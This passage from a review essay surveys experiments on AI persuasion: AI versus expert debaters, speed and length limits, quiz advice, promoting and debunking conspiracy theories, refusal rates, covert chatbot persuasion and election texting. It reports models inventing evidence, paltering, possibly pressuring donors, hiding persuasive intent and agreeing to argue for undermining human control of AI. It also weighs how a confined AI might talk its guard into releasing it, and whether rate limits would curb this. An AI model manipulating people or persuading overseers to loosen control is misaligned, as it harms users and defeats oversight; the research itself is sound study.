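That last figure is uncertain. The statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the three factors overlap heavily. Every GPT-3 result came from single messages and every Claude result from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe and may reflect the same overlap. Hölbling and colleagues warn that they may have overfitted the data.

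Tadepalli nevertheless uses the meta-analysis to explain why AI is ahead in newer studies, which test frontier models in live conversation. This is plausible, but the seven studies can't confirm it. They also provide little evidence about experts, because most of the humans in them were ordinary writers and crowd workers.

### Crowd workers, canvassers and world champions

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) provides a much stronger test. It reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to sway 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Hackenburg had also led the UK study of 19 models. The AI persuaders in the new experiments were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

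In the first three experiments, British Prolific users rated their agreement with one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the policy again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI persuaders to prioritize giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the UK study.

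The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies by vote and did an average of eight hours of paid research. For the third experiment, the researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

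Most of these people also had a financial incentive to persuade. The best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament players and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 times their effectiveness relative to the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
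| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI had an effect of about 12.9 points, more than 1.5 times that of the debaters. It was more persuasive on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed, who had the most room to change their views, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue.

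No individual persuader did better than AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below AI's average in those experiments. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, because most people had only 8 to 25 conversations and some were bound to do well by luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates if every persuader had been equal to AI. An exceptional persuader may still exist outside the sample.

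The world-class debaters were only about 1 point ahead of the crowd workers who had won the tournament, and the canvassers were slightly behind them. Debaters learn to impress judges and charity canvassers learn to ask for money, but neither skill is quite the same as changing a stranger's view of the monarchy in a chat window. "Expert" therefore means something narrower here than in chess, where a grandmaster is far better than a talented amateur.

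### Can experts learn from the AI?

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them. The second experiment tested whether persuaders could do the same. For this, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and reread their own conversations with a note of how far each listener had moved. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

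Until then, nobody had told the debaters how persuasive they had been. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (range −0.5 to +2.5), so they may not have improved at all.

Coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them. In the debaters' first experiment, its lead had been 6.0 points. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller because it uses AI's average across all three experiments.)

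### Fifty words every minute and a half

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds. AI's replies averaged 294 words and were ready in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would take

294 ÷ 54 × 95 ≈ 517 seconds

or more than eight and a half minutes, in a conversation that typically lasted 14.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned some people in the second experiment to a slower, terser AI. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit, and some consistently wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day:

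target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose a model has had 40% of its planned conversations and has averaged 60 words per message. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If it keeps to that, its final average will be 51.

Under these limits on speed and length, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to +1.6. The same models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive. Because people were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is strong evidence that speed and length caused most or all of AI's lead.

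The result also helps explain why GPT-4 only roughly tied with its opponents in the earlier debates when it had no personal data, because it wrote just a sentence or two at a time. But those opponents were ordinary people, whereas the newer models tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who had been paid to prepare for 16 hours. Even at human speed, AI was about twice as persuasive as a random layperson, which is more than the argument from text prediction leads us to expect. The models' later training and the researchers' choice of a strategy that had already proved effective may explain the difference.

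### What the number of claims can prove

Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length matter because they let AI provide more facts. Limiting both cut the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people rated the slower AI as more human.

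Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a small number of group averages. The first two experiments had only four human groups: random laypeople, tournament winners, and the debaters before and after coaching. Those groups also differed in talent, practice and pay, any of which could have made them both more persuasive and more inclined to cite facts.

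The experiment with limits doesn't settle the matter, because a shorter reply has not only fewer facts but also fewer examples, fewer answers to objections and less explanation of why a fact matters. A person who waits a minute and a half for two sentences may also lose interest.

The tie suggests that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. If an extra 1.6 claims was a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 per conversation. The slower AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters chose more persuasive claims or made up for the difference in some other way. When the researchers compared persuaders who made the same number of claims, including the slower AI, human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

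There is therefore good evidence that AI out-persuades humans because it writes more, most likely because longer replies contain more facts. To confirm that facts are the reason, researchers would have to separate the effects of length and information by giving people long replies with few facts and short replies with many.

This is rational persuasion if the facts are accurate and listeners can weigh them. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for almost anyone to check them. Some listeners may have judged the case by how much evidence there seemed to be. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

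### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, persuaders tried to get listeners to donate money. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

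Previous work had found that filling a conversation with information changes people's actions less than their opinions, so the researchers gave Claude a different strategy for this contest. They told it to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

According to the June version of the paper, a conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a chat about something else, while a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.4 pence. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

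Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the gap of 10.8 pence. The range for the canvassers' effect is 0 to 12.8 pence, so the true ratio could be far higher or well below two. Linch's more basic objection is that a decision about a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The firm's records show that its canvassers had raised an average of £36.50 per donor, and people who will give away 17 pence of a bonus they have just received may not give £36.50 of their own money.

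The listeners also rated the persuaders on seven techniques that might lead someone to donate. Claude scored higher on all of them, including six that nobody had told it to use. The largest gaps were for helping people plan how they would act and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. The latter can be a form of pressure, so this may be evidence that Claude manipulated people without being asked to. But the same listeners also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and people who like a conversation may rate everything about it highly. Counting the techniques in the transcripts would be more reliable.

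### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey. About ten months had passed since the typical conversation in the first two experiments, and about five since the canvassers' conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the human persuaders. People who had taken part in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

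The follow-up doesn't show that AI's arguments last longer than people's. AI kept about 15% of its original effect. If the debaters had kept the same share of their 8.3 points, they would have had 1.2 points left, which is easy to miss in a survey like this. The researchers also hadn't planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments, and the people who answer a survey months later may not be typical of those who took part.

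The decline matters a great deal for a political campaign that talks to voters in spring and needs their votes in autumn, unless repeated conversations renew the effect. It matters less for a fundraiser who collects the money on the spot, and hardly at all for a confined AI asking a guard to let it out.

### Does winning by volume count as superhuman?

These experiments had people type, which favoured AI because people type more slowly than they speak. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. Much of AI's advantage in volume could therefore disappear in a spoken conversation, where people can also use their voices and faces to persuade. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human one.

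The chat software slowed people further. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could give its staff a file of prepared paragraphs, or put several people behind one account. Such a team might produce as much text as AI without becoming more skilled, though at a much higher cost.

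All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor or an old friend can draw on years of trust, and the experiments don't show that AI would beat either of them. The listeners were all paid to take part, so the persuaders didn't have to get their attention first. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them once you have it.

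Commentators disagree about how impressive the study is, partly because they mean different things by persuasion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, labels the results "superpersuasion" and calls them definitive. Tadepalli accepts that frontier models are superhuman persuaders on paper. Linch puts today's AI between the median person and the median professional, below both "peak human" and "genuinely superhuman" persuasion. Linch counts building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies as persuasion, as well as conversations about policy, and gives more weight to AI's apparent effects in the world than to experiments.

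AI is superhuman at persuading people in text conversations about public policy, where it beat every group of people the researchers could find. Its speed is as much a part of this ability as its vocabulary, because voters who talk to it online will face it at full speed. It makes no difference to them whether it persuades with brilliant arguments or just with more of them.

But Altman's prediction and the AI-box argument suggest a different ability, finding words that would move a person when no human's words could. There is no evidence of that here. The best models can produce far more than a human can, but at the same pace they did as well as well-prepared human experts and no better.

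On this evidence, limiting a dangerous AI system to 50 words every minute and a half would remove most of its persuasive advantage over a human expert. Its guard would still be talking to something as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and people with much less training have won the AI-box game.

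## Arguing for falsehoods: a quiz and conspiracy theories

When an AI changes someone's mind about a matter of opinion, such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy, nobody can say whether that person is now closer to the truth. Questions of fact allow a stricter test. A model that can persuade people only of true claims mostly informs them, but if it is equally persuasive with false ones, whoever instructs it can use it to manipulate people.

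### An adviser who may be lying

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with a ten-question quiz. Each question had two answers, and quiz takers earned money for choosing the right one. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

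| Partner and aim | Followed the advice | Answered correctly | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | | 70.2% | |
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Person, right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Person, wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 |

The first column includes people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of influence. (Everyone who follows true advice should be right, but the first two columns don't quite agree on this. The quiz included forecasts of future events, which may explain the gap.)

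Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans with both true and false advice, and its false advice changed accuracy by more points than its true advice. But accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. People working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, and Claude's true advice removed 12.2 of those 30 points, or 41%. Its false advice removed 15.1 of the 70 points they got right, or 22%. By that measure, Claude was nearly twice as effective when it told the truth, and the ratio was slightly higher for the human persuaders. Many quiz takers may simply have known the answer, so this doesn't show that they saw through bad arguments.

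In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's true advice raised quiz takers' accuracy by 8.3 points, and its false advice lowered it by 17.5. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than people only when the advice was false. Quiz takers followed its false advice 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders. For true advice, the rates were 91.9% and 89.8%, too close to tell apart.

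That is weak evidence of a special talent for deception, because when nine in ten people already follow true advice, even a much better persuader can raise that share only slightly. The follow-up also had no human persuaders, so the comparison uses those from the first study and only the question types used in both.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Only its false advice lost a significant amount of influence. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People can evidently learn to distrust an AI, at least when they know enough to notice that its advice is false.

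Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote 14. In the contest with expert debaters, speed and length explained most or all of AI's lead. Here, an exploratory analysis suggested that words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", mattered more. These can't be the whole explanation either, since DeepSeek used them more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

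A quiz taker has little reason to cling to a wrong answer, but people who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence. Psychologists have often argued that they do so because their beliefs meet a need, such as a need for certainty or a sense of control.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard good enough counterarguments. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo was given each description and argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

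In the original analysis, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points on a 0–100 scale in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, compared with the control group, a fall of about 20%. Even people who rated the theory as extremely important to them shifted by about 6 points. In follow-up surveys for the first experiment, the effect was still there two months later. The political conversations in the UK study, by contrast, lost about two thirds of their effect in a month.

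The model mostly did this with accurate information. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

The finding looks sound, although its data needed correcting. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's criteria for including participants differed from those in its analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the published dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected version as *Data from* in September 2026. It has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan has reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

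### Talking people into them

In the experiments above, the AI always argued for the side with better evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models argued both sides. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against the theory and, in three of the experiments, allowed it to invent evidence. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

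The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment. The experiments had no control group, but people who had talked about unrelated subjects in earlier experiments had barely changed their beliefs.

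The ordinary model's safeguards made little difference, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. In one of these, GPT-4o used made-up evidence to argue that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99.

All participants had read a consent form warning that information in the study might be inaccurate. Yet in the first experiment, those who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments 4.1 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.8 among those who heard the case against. The first group also found the model more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 for the second group. Part of the reason may be that participants had picked theories they found half plausible, so arguments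 for a theory partly matched their own views.

True arguments were more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount, an advantage that the average effects don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while true ones led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

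Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably misled them. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. False beliefs were therefore easy to correct minutes after people had acquired them, but the second model could respond to exactly what the first had said. People misled by a real propagandist may not get such a correction until months later, if at all.

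### What people would post

The fourth experiment tested four newer models and asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. They also rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, and the results varied widely when they told the models to argue for the theory:

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | Its claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
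|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Claude told the fewest falsehoods of the three models that usually complied, and it had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but telling more falsehoods didn't guarantee a larger effect. When the same three models argued against the theory, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

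Arguments for and against a theory differed much more in their effect on what people would post than in their effect on what people believed. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for a theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by 9 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguments against a theory changed what people would post about three times as much as arguments for it.

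Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The difference was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved the AI's way, which supports this explanation. Such caution helps on social media, where a false belief can't spread far if nobody repeats it. It helps less when someone can act on a false belief without announcing it, as a voter can in a polling booth or a guard can when alone with an AI.

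No one posted anything, because the researchers thought it unethical to make people spread conspiracy theories. People may be more cautious in an experiment than they normally are on their phones.

### Telling a model to use only the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief it produced fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly less than before. In the UK study, the methods that made models more persuasive had mostly made them less accurate, but here requiring accuracy reduced the model's persuasiveness little or not at all when it argued for the truth.

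The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as told, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it made a case for the theory, but with only about 64% of its earlier effect, or 7.6 points. Together these give

0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

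which is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failures to comply. By these figures, though, the weaker arguments account for slightly more of it: they took the effect from 11.9 to 7.6, and the failures to comply took it the rest of the way.

The instruction is a proof of concept, because anyone who wants a model to lie can leave it out. It also didn't stop the model from misleading people. To suggest that the Moon landings were a hoax, a chatbot can truthfully say that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union and that NASA no longer has the original recordings of the first moonwalk. If it doesn't mention the rocks the astronauts brought back, the listener ends up worse informed even though every statement is accurate. Researchers call this paltering, and under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions it would be manipulation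 if it misrepresents the evidence as a whole.

Even when the model was free to lie, it seems to have often paltered, or misled people with true claims. In the second experiment, most of what GPT-4o offered in support of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of those conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 11.5 points, nearly the same as the overall average. It is therefore a little puzzling that telling the model to be truthful weakened its arguments so much. The instruction may also have affected more than accuracy, for instance by making the model add caveats.

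### Models that refuse

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, without any special instruction to do so. A leading model can therefore have a safeguard that favours the truth, though the other three developers had not built one that worked in this study.

In *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tests how willing models are to argue for a much wider range of harmful views. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from "Cake is better than pie" to calls for violence. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and a third judges whether the first is trying to persuade. The test doesn't measure whether the arguments work, because trying them on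 real people would be unethical and the researchers don't trust simulated people to react realistically.

The test exposed a gap in models' safety training. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade somebody else to commit one. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that even the relatively cautious Claude Opus 4 agreed to persuade people of around 30% of the most clearly harmful statements. Further training on harmful examples removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals.

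*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports the newest results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements, regardless of how much they reasoned. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time.

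The models improved less on other subjects. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time to argue for conspiracy theories or for statements that would undermine human control of AI, such as "You should grant me root access to the system." A boxed AI would want something similar from its guard. The result shows that training had not taught the models to reliably refuse to make such arguments, but they were instructed to make them, so it doesn't show that they would try to persuade a guard unprompted.

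Such safeguards also depend on who controls the model. In a small student project that repeated part of FAR.AI's test, Begmuratov found that four freely downloadable models argued for conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time. A propagandist could avoid GPT-5.2's refusals by using one of these models instead.

### Do people detect bad arguments?

According to one reassuring view, none of this should matter much, because people are less gullible than is often assumed and strong arguments move them more than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so the truth should benefit most when AI makes arguments easy to produce. Hugo Mercier's doubts about AI persuasion fit this view.

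The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the result to some of the oldest and most entrenched theories and attributed the effect mainly to factual content. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on believing that machines are impartial. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the method works even on theories that are still emerging. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Thomas Costello took the original findings as grounds for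 optimism about people's "willingness to update their beliefs when shown good arguments".

But an experiment in which the AI only tells the truth can't show whether people detect bad arguments. They might change their minds because they recognise good evidence, or because they accept anything that sounds like it. To find out which, researchers have to offer bad evidence too. When Costello and his colleagues did so, the bad evidence persuaded people about as well as the good evidence on average, and people rated it more highly.

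This is strong evidence against the idea that people can tell good arguments from bad ones in the middle of a conversation. GPT-4o typically made about a dozen checkable claims in less than six minutes, and listeners had no practical way to check them. It was most persuasive with people who already trusted AI. More educated people were only slightly harder to persuade, and political views made no reliable difference. A friendly manner may make people easier to mislead. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people trusted chatbots more when their style was more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong".

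A weaker version of the reassuring view still holds. People resist falsehoods when they can check them against something, such as their own knowledge in the quiz or a rebuttal after the conversation. They are also reluctant to pass on claims they can't vouch for, and the evidence that persuades them most tends to be true. All participants in the 2026 experiments were undecided, so firm sceptics might be much harder to talk into a conspiracy theory.

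Giving people a way to check claims is therefore more promising than relying on their instincts. The Penn State researchers found that verification tools made users more sceptical of a chatbot's claims. Such tools would help less against paltering, though, because an argument that the Moon landing was faked can consist entirely of true statements, and a tool that checks one claim at a time would pass them all.

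## Covert persuasion over eight weeks and the 2026 US elections

Outside experiments, people who use AI to persuade others have to get their attention first, so a model could persuade well in studies and still have little influence in ordinary life. Elections are a good place to look for that influence because campaigns have a strong incentive to use whatever works.

### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

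Chatbots can change how voters feel about candidates, at least when the voters listen. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the US presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish national elections of 2025, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants said which candidate they preferred and explained why in writing. A chatbot received the explanation and argued for a candidate whom the researchers had picked at random. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes its instructions, which were to be positive and respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the person's views. The American conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*

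The chatbots had their largest effects on people who had opposed the candidate. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives these figures:

| Election | Participants | Shift among the candidate's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

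The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage because it uses the American group that moved most. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect across all the American participants was 2 to 3 points. This is still larger than the average effect of political advertising on actual vote choices, which they estimate at less than 1 percentage point.

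People probably change their views less on subjects they already know well. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted views by roughly 10 to 14 points. It is less clear why Canadian and Polish voters moved so much more than Americans.

The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, which fits the UK study of 19 models. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, compares this to social media, where users on the right also share more inaccurate information. The models may have picked up the imbalance from human text, but the researchers didn't trace where the claims came from.

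About a third of the effect remained a month later. AI conversations also affect more than people's stated opinions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

But all of these people had volunteered, and those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. David Rand, another senior researcher on the *Nature* study, points out that a chatbot can persuade only those who engage with it, which Waldron calls "a high bar to clear".

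### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes while it tried to influence them on the side. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
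- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

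The open conversation in the third group worked about as well as those in the UK study, so the result can't easily be explained by unusually stubborn participants or by a policy that nobody changes their mind about.

The covert effect may not even be real. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and a simple comparison of two group averages would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) ≈ 0.085 standard deviations

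The true effect could then be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range. Even if the effect were 0.12, two months of covert persuasion would have had only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

The result depends heavily on how often the policy came up, since a request for a recipe or help with an email gives the chatbot no natural opening to discuss economics. The covert effect was about 9% of the open one. That could happen if one user in eleven had a single conversation as persuasive as the open kind and the rest had none, which would make the chatbot a strong persuader with few opportunities. It could also happen if everyone had several exchanges that each had very little effect, which would make the chatbot a weak persuader.

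Secrecy by itself probably didn't weaken the arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a 1,500-person experiment in which a version of GPT-5.6 argued for an assigned position over two to six turns. Some participants saw only a label saying the content was AI-generated. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, so hiding that intent should give a chatbot an advantage.

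However, hiding the intent to persuade also limits what a chatbot can write, and may rule out the method that works best. Speed and length gave AI most or all of its lead over expert debaters, but a chatbot would reveal its intent if it answered a passing question with dozens of claims about economic policy.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right, but the experiment covered only one policy. The openly persuasive conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than any early effect of the covert chatbot.

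A small average effect can also matter when the audience is very large. If a chatbot with 100 million users led 1% of them to switch sides on a policy, that would be a million people. Few organisations could attempt this, because it requires control of a popular chatbot, but a large developer could.

### Text messages in the midterms

A political campaign usually has no chatbot that voters already use, so it has to contact them itself. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI systems to text voters and reply to their answers.

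CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't want, but his campaign used AI chatbots as another way to make people feel heard. Such chatbots work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day, and record what voters care about. Campaigns also use some of them to try to change voters' minds.

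Some of the bots text in the style of the candidate. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expected the bots to revolutionise campaigning by answering questions and collecting voters' concerns. Others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve.

The available numbers support the second group. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot. Of those who did, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

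Suppose that the chatbot is as persuasive as the best result from Massachusetts and moves everyone who replies by 14 points. The average shift across all the voters it texted is then

0.017 × 14 ≈ 0.24 points

If it persuades only the 15% of repliers who stay engaged, the average falls to

0.017 × 0.15 × 14 ≈ 0.04 points

The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because the American participants in the *Nature* study shifted their views after six minutes rather than an hour, although an hour of texting may include long pauses. The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical. Some will be supporters whose views can't shift much further, and others will be opponents who want an argument.

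An advertisement can do as well with a much smaller effect on each person. If half of the targeted voters see it and it moves them by half a point, the average shift across all targeted voters is 0.25 points. A persuader with 28 times the effect on each person has no advantage over the advertisement if it reaches only about 1/29 as many people.

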